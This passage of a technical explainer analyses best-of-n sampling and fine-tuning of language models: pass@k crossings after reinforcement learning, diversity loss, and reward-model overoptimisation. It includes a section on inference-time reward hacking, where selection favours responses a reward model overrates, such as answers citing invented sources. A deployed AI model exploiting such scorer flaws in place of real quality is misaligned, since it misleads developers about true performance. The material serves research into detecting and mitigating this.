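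Narrowing can still be useful to a user who receives only one answer. Half of the reference policy's answers have a quality below 0, compared with fewer than 1% of the tuned policy's, and the tuned policy's mean quality is also higher.

Fine-tuning can also lead a policy to sometimes give good answers that the reference policy almost never gave. When answers are either right or wrong, a policy that solves a problem with probability p per attempt solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸ under best-of-8 with a perfect selector. Raising p from 50% to 90% adds 40 percentage points to single-sample accuracy but only 0.4 points to best-of-8 accuracy. Raising p from 1% to 5% adds 4 points to single-sample accuracy and 26 points to best-of-8 accuracy. Eight samples are too few to show gains on much rarer answers, since best-of-8 accuracy is still below 1% after p rises from 0.01% to 0.1%.

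### How many reference answers is one tuned answer worth?

In the example, the tuned policy's single answer has an average quality of 1.0, between the reference policy's best of 3 (0.85) and best of 4 (1.03). One tuned answer is therefore about as good, on average, as the best of four reference answers chosen by a perfect selector. This "equivalent n" measures improvement as a number of samples, so it doesn't depend on the unit of the reward-model score. It also shows how much generation the fine-tuning could save.

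For win rates, equivalent n has a simple formula if the same scorer selects and judges and there are no ties. The best of n reference answers then beats a single reference answer with odds of n to 1. A tuned policy with a win rate of W against the reference policy has an equivalent n of

$$\frac{W}{1-W}.$$

The tuned policy's single-sample win rate of 82% gives an equivalent n of 4.7. This is slightly higher than the equivalent n based on average quality because a win rate doesn't count how large each win or loss is.

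Equivalent n depends on the selector as well as the policies. With a weak selector, each extra reference answer improves the selected answer less, so the reference policy needs more answers to match the fine-tuned policy. A large equivalent n can therefore reflect a weak selector instead of effective fine-tuning.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using an oracle verifier, which knows the correct answer, to select the best sample. They fine-tuned several models on 17,000 long solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and sampled up to 128 answers per problem from the original models. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, a single answer from a fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the original model.

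The fine-tuned models' answers were also much longer. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model on about 4,600 long solutions, and its average answer on OlympiadBench grew from 1,275 tokens to 8,616. One long answer therefore used about as many tokens as seven short ones, well within the range of 2 to 16. With an equal token budget, fine-tuning may not have beaten sampling with an oracle. But an oracle is rarely available, and an ordinary selector would have needed more samples to match the fine-tuned model.

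A best-of-n curve for each policy shows whether the improvement from fine-tuning persists as n grows. Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model to follow instructions about writing style and plotted these curves before and after training. The tuned model scored higher at every n tested and needed far fewer samples to reach a given score. However, the same language-model judge seems to have both selected and scored the responses, so the curves don't provide independent evidence of quality.

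### Where post-training loses diversity

As in the worked example, real models' answers often become more alike during fine-tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this through 13 published versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning by the average distance between their sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning).

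The versions belong to three training routes. The Think route begins with long reasoning examples from two teacher models, and the Instruct route uses answers from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
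|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost diversity at different stages, which suggests that the training data matter as well as the method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost most of its diversity. Preventing the Think models from reasoning before they answered did not restore the diversity of their answers, so the loss was not a side effect of the reasoning format.

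Lower diversity harms best-of-n only if it removes good answers, and some of the lost diversity is just variety among mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all responses with that of correct responses alone. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained among correct responses, compared with 38% on the programming benchmark MBPP. In creative writing, the final Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A measure of textual diversity therefore can't replace a best-of-n comparison.

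On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 Think model was right on 93% of single attempts and the base model on 56%. With 16 attempts per problem (pass@16), every version of Olmo 3 solved between 94% and 97% of the problems, so the Think model's lead over the base model shrank from 37 points to at most 3.

A model that leads on single answers can also fall behind when several samples are drawn. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) followed small models through supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. Accuracy on single answers kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. The models increasingly put most of their probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

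Part of the explanation is how errors are spread across problems. If e is a policy's error rate on a problem, the share of problems still unsolved after two attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2]=(\mathbb{E}[e])^2+\mathrm{Var}(e).$$

If one policy solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a single-sample accuracy of 50%. Their pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, is 99.6% for the first and 50% for the second. Fine-tuning can therefore raise single-sample accuracy and still reduce pass@8, if it makes the policy reliably right on some problems and reliably wrong on others.

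Dang and colleagues found that averaging the weights of the final model with those of a version saved early in fine-tuning recovered almost all of the lost pass@k. The averaged model also had higher single-sample accuracy than the final model, and it did 5% to 7% better on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, when a reward model or a majority vote chose among many answers. Raising the sampling temperature instead restored some variety but lowered single-sample accuracy.

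Reinforcement learning can concentrate probability too. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, traced this to the choice of each token. A policy samples its most probable token most often, so that token receives the most reinforcement when answers are correct. When an incorrect answer contains a less probable token, training lowers that token's probability, and much of the lost probability moves to the favourite. If p_v is the probability of token v at some point in an answer, K samples that reach this point contain an expected

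$$\sum_v \left(1-(1-p_v)^K\right)$$

different next tokens. As the favourite's probability approaches 1, this number also approaches 1, so additional samples mostly repeat the same reasoning.

The CaSP training method spreads reinforcement across several probable tokens and penalises the most probable one more heavily when the answer is wrong. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised pass@1 by 17.6% and pass@256 by 4.1% over the base model. The usual trade-off between single-sample and many-sample performance is therefore avoidable, at least on the mathematics benchmarks tested.

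### When pass@k curves cross

A crossing like the one in the worked example became central to a debate about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, plotted pass@k for base models and their reinforcement-learned versions. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at k = 128. They used pass@k instead of best-of-n because an imperfect selector could miss correct answers that a policy can produce.

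Visible crossings can be misleading because the points on a pass@k curve are computed from the same answers. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) therefore uses a stricter test, with one confidence band for the whole curve of differences between two models. To pass, the trained model must be clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger k. Of nine public models tested at the usual length limits, only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed, and only before a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine, including the Qwen model, as their main evidence, and all four curves visibly crossed.

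The limit on answer length can create or hide a crossing between two models' curves. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, the version trained with reinforcement learning, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, these shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the curves did cross, with statistical support.

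Yang then tested four models at the higher limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data. The table gives each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | First k at which it falls behind (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | 12 to 63 |
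| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | 34 or later, if at all |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | 6 or later, if at all |

As k increased, the base models overtook only the two smaller of the four fine-tuned models. At k = 8, the first three fine-tuned models in the table were still clearly ahead of their base models. Eight samples can show a lead shrinking, but they would have missed both of these reversals.

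The same limitation applies to evidence against crossings. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that, after reinforcement learning, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed well ahead of their base models up to k = 16, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead narrowed. Most of the crossings found elsewhere occur at larger k, which these curves don't cover.

### The dispute over what a crossing proves

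Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a policy more likely to find solutions that its base model could already produce, and that it loses some solutions in the process. Because a base model might reach the right number by luck in hundreds of attempts, the team checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming benchmarks, where lucky guesses are unlikely to pass a full set of tests, gave similar curves.

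Wen, Liu and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that lucky answers do explain the crossing. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. They used an 8-billion-parameter language model to check the reasoning in answers from a 32-billion-parameter base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The trained version scored higher than the base model on this measure at every K up to 1,024.

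They also proved that rewarding correct answers makes correct reasoning more likely, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. The proof assumes that the policy produces large groups of samples containing both right and wrong answers. The hardest problems rarely yield such groups, so the theorem doesn't rule out losses on those problems. The two teams' checks of reasoning are hard to compare because one team checked a few dozen problems by hand and the other used an automated judge.

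Another test uses only problems that the base model fails. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *MATH-Beyond* from problems that open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Given the same number of attempts, three models trained with reinforcement learning solved between 5% and 10% of the problems that their shared base model had failed, and a fourth solved 21% of its own base model's failures. Two models trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved 59% and 66%.

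The low figures for reinforcement learning support Yue and colleagues' view, especially since the benchmark draws partly on the dataset used to train one of the models. But these figures may overstate how many solutions were new. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing on all 1,024, so it might solve some of the selected problems on a second run. The two kinds of model also had different base models and training, so the contrast between them is suggestive at best.

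Yang's results suggest a cause that neither side proposed, which is that the trained model settled on one repeated wrong answer for 2% to 3% of problems. These problems accounted for the losses at large k, while hard problems improved on average. Giving the model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from did not fix most of these failures. Two competition problems show how much the effect of training varied. Each had 14 correct answers in 128 attempts before training, and afterward ProRL-1.5B solved one of them 105 times in 128 and the other not once.

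A statistically supported crossing is good evidence that training damaged the policy's performance on some problems, but weak evidence that training taught it nothing, since severe losses on a few problems can outweigh gains on many other hard problems when k is large. Fine-tuning doesn't always cause a crossing. In a controlled experiment with one 1.5-billion-parameter base model, Yang found that four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096, while a version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

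### Training a policy for best-of-n

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of a single response. If the finished system will select from n responses, developers can instead maximise the expected reward of the selected one:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{(n)}(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)].$$

Here π⁽ⁿ⁾ is the policy that results from selection, and the reward R can differ from the selector's score. With a perfect selector, best-of-n accuracy on a problem the policy solves with probability p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a small increase in p raises this accuracy by n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ times as much. At n = 8, this factor is 3.8 for a problem the policy solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training for best-of-8 therefore puts more weight on hard problems and little on those that eight attempts would almost certainly solve.

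In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) developed this objective for reinforcement learning, along with a supervised version that maximises the probability of expert answers under π⁽ⁿ⁾. Gradient-based training can't directly handle the abrupt choice of the highest score, so they approximated π⁽ⁿ⁾ by multiplying the probability of each response by exp(λQ), where Q is the response's win rate against the policy's own samples and λ grows with n. This has the same exponential form as the policy that Gui and colleagues found to have the highest win rate at a given KL divergence.

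With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, these methods raised best-of-32 accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 4 points, to 30.8%, and pass@32 by 7 points, to 67%. The larger gain in pass@32 shows that the selector turned only part of the policy's improvement into better final answers. On HumanEval, pass@16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1%.

For open-ended tasks, InfAlign, the framework by Balashankar and colleagues, maximises an "inference-time win rate". In its best-of-4 version, each policy generates four responses, a selector keeps the best from each set, and the two winners are compared. The training objective is

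$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{W\big(\pi^{(n)},\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(n)}\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\},$$

where W is the win rate and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty applies to the policies themselves, before selection.

The team proved that standard RLHF can solve this problem if developers transform the reward first. In practice, they convert the reward-model scores to ranks, apply a function suited to the selection procedure, and then run RLHF. Their equations show that this function should depend on n. If scores are continuous and the policy is still close to the reference, the ideal reward for a response at percentile u is proportional to u²ⁿ⁻¹, apart from a constant. Without selection, a median response gets half the reward of the best one. At best-of-4 it gets less than 1% as much, because it would almost never win.

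InfAlign raised inference-time win rates by 3% to 8% over other RLHF methods in tests on helpfulness and summarisation, and on a harmlessness task that selected the worst of n responses. The gain is more convincing because the judge was separate from the reward model used in training.

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) extends the idea to several ways of using multiple samples, including majority voting. It multiplies each ordinary training update by a weight that reflects how much the update would improve the final result. For best-of-n in reinforcement learning, the weight is n·uⁿ⁻¹, the same factor by which selection changes the probability of a response at percentile u.

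One experiment used supervised fine-tuning to train four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on MATH, one with the ordinary objective and three with pass@n as the target. The models learned to give answers without written solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training objective | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8 | 29.6 | 37.9 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
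| pass@4 | 15.2 | 30.5 | 39.9 | 49.2 | 63.8 |
| pass@16 | 14.5 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| pass@64 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 38.7 | 49.4 | 67.6 |

Each of the four policies is the best for at least one number of attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning scores highest with a single attempt and lowest at pass@8, pass@16 and pass@64. The model trained for pass@64 scores 2.3 points lower than the ordinary one with one attempt and 7.8 points higher with 64. The differences at pass@8 are small compared with the standard error of about 2.2 points for each result, so the pass@8 results don't clearly distinguish these policies, although the pass@64 results distinguish the best from the worst.

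## How does an imperfect reward model distort the result as n grows?

With a perfect selector, extra samples can only improve the chosen answer. A real reward model overrates some responses and underrates others, and best-of-n tends to choose the ones it overrates. As n grows, the score of the selected response therefore rises faster than its quality, which can eventually fall.

### Independent noise

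Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. For a given prompt, quality has mean μ and standard deviation σ_q, and the error has mean 0 and standard deviation σ_e. If m_n is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the best of n responses has on average

$$\text{score}=\mu+m_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2},\qquad \text{quality}=\mu+m_n\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

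At n = 8, m_n is 1.42. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-8 raises the score by 2.01 and quality by 1.01, so half of the apparent gain is error. Noisier scores increase the measured gain but reduce the true gain. If the error's standard deviation is 2, the score rises by 3.18 and quality by only 0.64.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this distortion to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

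However, independent normal noise can't make expected quality fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that under these assumptions, each extra point of score adds an expected σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_e²) points of quality. This fraction is positive however large the noise is, so more selection always helps a little. Quality did fall in the paper's experiments, so real reward models must make other kinds of errors.

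### Errors that make quality fall

The reward model's errors may have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The highest of many scores then usually comes from an extreme error rather than exceptional quality. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the quality of the selected response rises at first as n grows, then falls back towards that of an ordinary response.

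Systematic errors can push quality below that level. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of a policy's responses perfectly, and the quality of these responses follows a standard normal distribution. The other 1% cite invented sources and have a quality of −2, but the reward model scores them above all the others because of those citations.

| n | Chance that a flawed response is among the samples | Expected quality of the selected response |
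|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 8 | 8% | 1.16 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.28 |
| 128 | 72% | −0.73 |

Quality peaks at n = 13. This reward model ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly, so it would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test. Best-of-n finds the remaining errors because it selects the response with the highest score.

### A reversal at best-of-8

Even independent normal noise can reverse a comparison between two policies if the reward model is noisier on one policy's responses than on the other's. Suppose the reference policy's quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's error on its responses has standard deviation 0.5. Fine-tuning raises the mean quality to 0.3 and lowers the standard deviation of quality to 0.5, but the policy now writes in ways the reward model judges less accurately, so the standard deviation of the error rises to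 1.5. The table gives the tuned policy's lead over the reference policy.

| n | Lead in score | Lead in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.78 | −0.46 |
| 8 | 0.96 | −0.75 |
| 16 | 1.12 | −1.00 |

The average score is accurate on single samples because the errors cancel. At best-of-8, the reference policy has a score of 1.59 and a quality of 1.27, while the tuned policy has a score of 2.55 and a quality of 0.53. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that fine-tuning had greatly improved the best-of-8 results, when it had made the selected answers worse.

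Part of the loss in quality comes from the narrower range of the tuned policy's answers and would occur even with a perfect selector. The score is misleading because the noise differs between the two policies. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, the tuned policy would trail by 0.29 in score and 0.47 in quality at best-of-8, and the score would rank the policies correctly.

In this example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.89 for the reference policy's responses and 0.32 for the tuned policy's. Testing the reward model only on the reference policy's responses would not reveal the problem. An evaluator therefore needs trusted quality ratings for some responses from each policy.

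### The 2022 scaling laws

Measuring how far quality falls behind the score takes a very large number of trusted judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges, and treated its score as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, kept a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following.

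The team then optimised the policy against each proxy, either with best-of-n or with reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β.

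Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell less. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller policy because it started with a higher gold reward. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

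Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to overoptimise. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first gave less gold reward for the same proxy reward, but it reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly the two methods exploit a reward model. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early. The team warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

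"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the α term partly to ordinary noise and the β term mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Gold reward changes smoothly with n on average, but erratically on individual prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the sample scored highest by a 12-million-parameter proxy at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55.

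Best-of-8 lies near the start of these curves, at d = 1.10, compared with 2.43 at n = 1,000 and about 3.2 at n = 60,000. If a proxy's gold reward peaked at n = 1,000, best-of-8 would achieve 70% of the peak gain under the formula. A worse proxy could peak earlier. The gold reward is itself a reward model's score, so the curves do not show any errors that the gold model and the proxies share.

### How much preference data does selection need?

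Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a proxy learns from M preference comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from the reference policy, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The K part is the limit that Mroueh proved, σ√(2K). The log M part follows from how little the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. If a fraction p of all responses are possible answers to a given prompt, the policy can make an informed choice among about 2pM responses at most, and the best of these has an expected gain of no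 more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes within a constant factor of the combined limit, by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses. The same rate holds if the label noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The team sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter policy, paired them for comparison, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then tested each proxy at values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward.

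With accurate labels, √log M explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, depending on the proxy's size and the optimisation method. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the accurate ones, √log M explained 94.7% to 96.3%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. Log M was harder to rule out because, for the smallest proxy, it fitted about as well as √log M, and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

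Either way, extra data helps only a little. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by about 40%.

The experiments tested only how the peak depends on M, not where K becomes the limit. By the formula, K is the limit at best-of-8, because eight samples allow 1.20 nats, whereas log M is 6.4 for 600 comparisons. A small p would lower the data limit, but that limit would fall below 1.20 nats only if pM were less than about 1.2, or roughly one relevant comparison per prompt.

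Training data still matters at n = 8. The formula describes the best that any method could achieve, and a proxy trained on 600 comparisons may select much less well than that. Noisy labels can also bring the peak close to eight samples. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which 25% label noise made best-of-n results worse beyond n = 16.

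### Is best-of-n the best use of an imperfect reward model?

The answer depends on how we measure quality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used expected true reward. They asked how close a selection method can come to a good target policy π* if it can only sample from the reference policy and consult a reward model. Two quantities matter for each prompt:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big],\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

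ε is the typical error of the reward model's score r̂ compared with the true reward r*, on the reference policy's responses. C is large if the target policy depends on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. For every method there are cases in which it falls short of the target by at least ε√C/4. For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most about

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

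ignoring constant factors, where R_max is the largest possible reward and n is not too small.

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the target's. The second term grows because selection can make a response up to n times as likely, so the mean squared error can be up to n times as large on selected responses. The typical error, which is the square root of this, can therefore be 2.8 times as large at n = 8 and 23 times as large at n = 512. The worst case occurs when the reward model's errors are concentrated on about one response in n, because best-of-n will often find such a response.

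At the best n, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, whereas the best possible method achieves a limit proportional to ε. Cutting the error 1,000-fold would therefore lower the limit 100-fold for best-of-n and 1,000-fold for the best method. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases no choice of n improves on the ε^(2/3) rate. Best-of-n does match the best rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, if no response is more than moderately more likely under the target policy than under the reference policy. They expect this condition to be too strict for most language models.

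Adam Block, one of the authors, revisited the question a year later. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured performance by win rate against the reference policy. They also replaced ε with a pairwise error ε_pw, the share of pairs of reference responses that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Under these measures, no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about

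$$\min_{M}\big\{M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}.$$

Here M caps the factor by which a method may raise any response's probability, and the last term is the part of the target policy's probability that exceeds this cap. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n reaches this limit to within a logarithmic factor, so it is close to optimal.

The verdict on best-of-n depends on the metric because expected reward reflects how good or bad each response is, while a win counts the same whatever its margin. Suppose 99% of the reference policy's responses have true rewards between 0 and 0.1, and the other 1% are brilliant, with a reward of 1. The reward model ranks the ordinary responses perfectly but puts the brilliant ones last. Best-of-8 then averages a true reward below 0.1, while a target policy that always gives brilliant responses averages 1. Measured by win rate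 against the reference policy, the target scores 99.5% and best-of-8 still scores about 88%. The proof that best-of-n is suboptimal relies on rare, extreme cases like this, which barely affect win rates.

The two results are compatible because they also make different assumptions about the reward model. A small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is usually the more natural measure because developers train reward models on comparisons and rarely have true numerical rewards.

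Both papers agree that too large an n does harm. A step in Sriraman and Block's proof shows that the win rate by the reward model's scores can exceed the true win rate by at most nε_pw, where ε_pw is the share of pairs the reward model misorders. Without ties, best-of-8 wins 88.9% of the time by the reward model's scores. If the reward model misorders 1% of pairs, the true win rate is at least 81%. At 5% the minimum falls to 49%, and from about 11% there is no guarantee. For comparison, the reward models in *DualEval* disagreed with people's votes on 12% to 43% of pairs.

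### Selection rules that reduce overoptimisation

The simplest remedy is to choose a smaller n. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true reward of best-of-n either only rises or only falls as n grows, or has a single turning point, so if it rises and then falls, there is one best n.

Their HedgeTune algorithm finds it from a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards. If r_t(u) is the true reward of a response at proxy percentile u, best-of-n has an expected true reward equal to the integral of r_t(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹. At the peak, the derivative with respect to n is zero:

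$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

At n = 8, the factor 1 + n ln u is positive only above the 88th percentile. Raising n beyond 8 therefore moves probability to the top 12% of responses by proxy score, which helps only if those responses are truly better than the ones they replace.

**Soft best-of-n** keeps n fixed but weakens the selection. It chooses each sampled response with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is its score. Setting λ to 0 gives a random choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. For the eight answers about stale bread, λ = 1 would select the highest-scoring answer 38% of the time and answer 3, the food chemist's favourite, 17%. With λ = 3, these figures would be 85% and 8%.

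Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy that was accurate except for the top 5% of responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. For n of about 50 or more, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test, with proxies trained on a larger reward model's preferences, tuning λ or n avoided the decline in true reward. When a proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

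Soft best-of-n needs no extra samples, but tuning it requires trusted scores for some responses. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores from a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model. They also proposed Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples for each prompt. It closely approximates the policy that RLHF is meant to produce and has only one setting to tune.

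**Limiting how much more likely a response can become** allows n to grow without increasing the risk. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples responses to set a score threshold, then accepts new responses with a probability that is zero below the threshold and rises linearly above it, so an extreme score brings only a limited advantage. A separate parameter sets that limit, and extra samples can't push expected reward below a guaranteed level. The method achieves the best possible rate for expected reward, but it needs somewhat more samples than best-of-n and still requires tuning the parameter. Sriraman and Block note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the algorithm or matched it with fewer samples. They also proved that the algorithm can do far worse than their own method on win rate.

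Their method draws N responses and picks one at random from the top-scoring fraction 1/M. With N = 64 and M = 8, it picks one of the top eight. By the selector's scores, this wins 93% of the time against a single sample, compared with 89% for best-of-8, and no response becomes more than about eight times as likely as in a single sample. However, it requires generating eight times as many responses as best-of-8, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the main method where n can be tuned.

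**Penalties** lower the scores of suspicious responses before selection. Ichihara and colleagues compared several, using 128 responses per prompt, five proxy reward models and three datasets. They used a separate reward model to compare the results with those of ordinary best-of-n, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Penalty on | Win rate against best-of-n (range, %) |
|---|---|
| Responses unlike the other samples | 49.0–62.2 |
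| Very short responses | 49.9–54.8 |
| Responses the policy rarely gives | 13.9–50.0 |
| The same, with a random choice among responses | 1.4–42.3 |

The first two penalties helped most when the reward model was nearly useless. Most of their results were close to 50%, and with the most accurate proxy they ranged from 49.9% to 51.6%. The 62.2% came from a proxy whose scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the judge's on that dataset. With that proxy, a randomly chosen response beat best-of-n 52.7% of the time. Ichihara and colleagues also needed a validation set to choose the strength of each penalty.

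Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise responses that appear atypical for the reward model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on a policy's ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and the selector subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. They tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with OASST, a small open reward model, and trained the network only on GSM8K problems. Each table cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at n = 512, in per cent.

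| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
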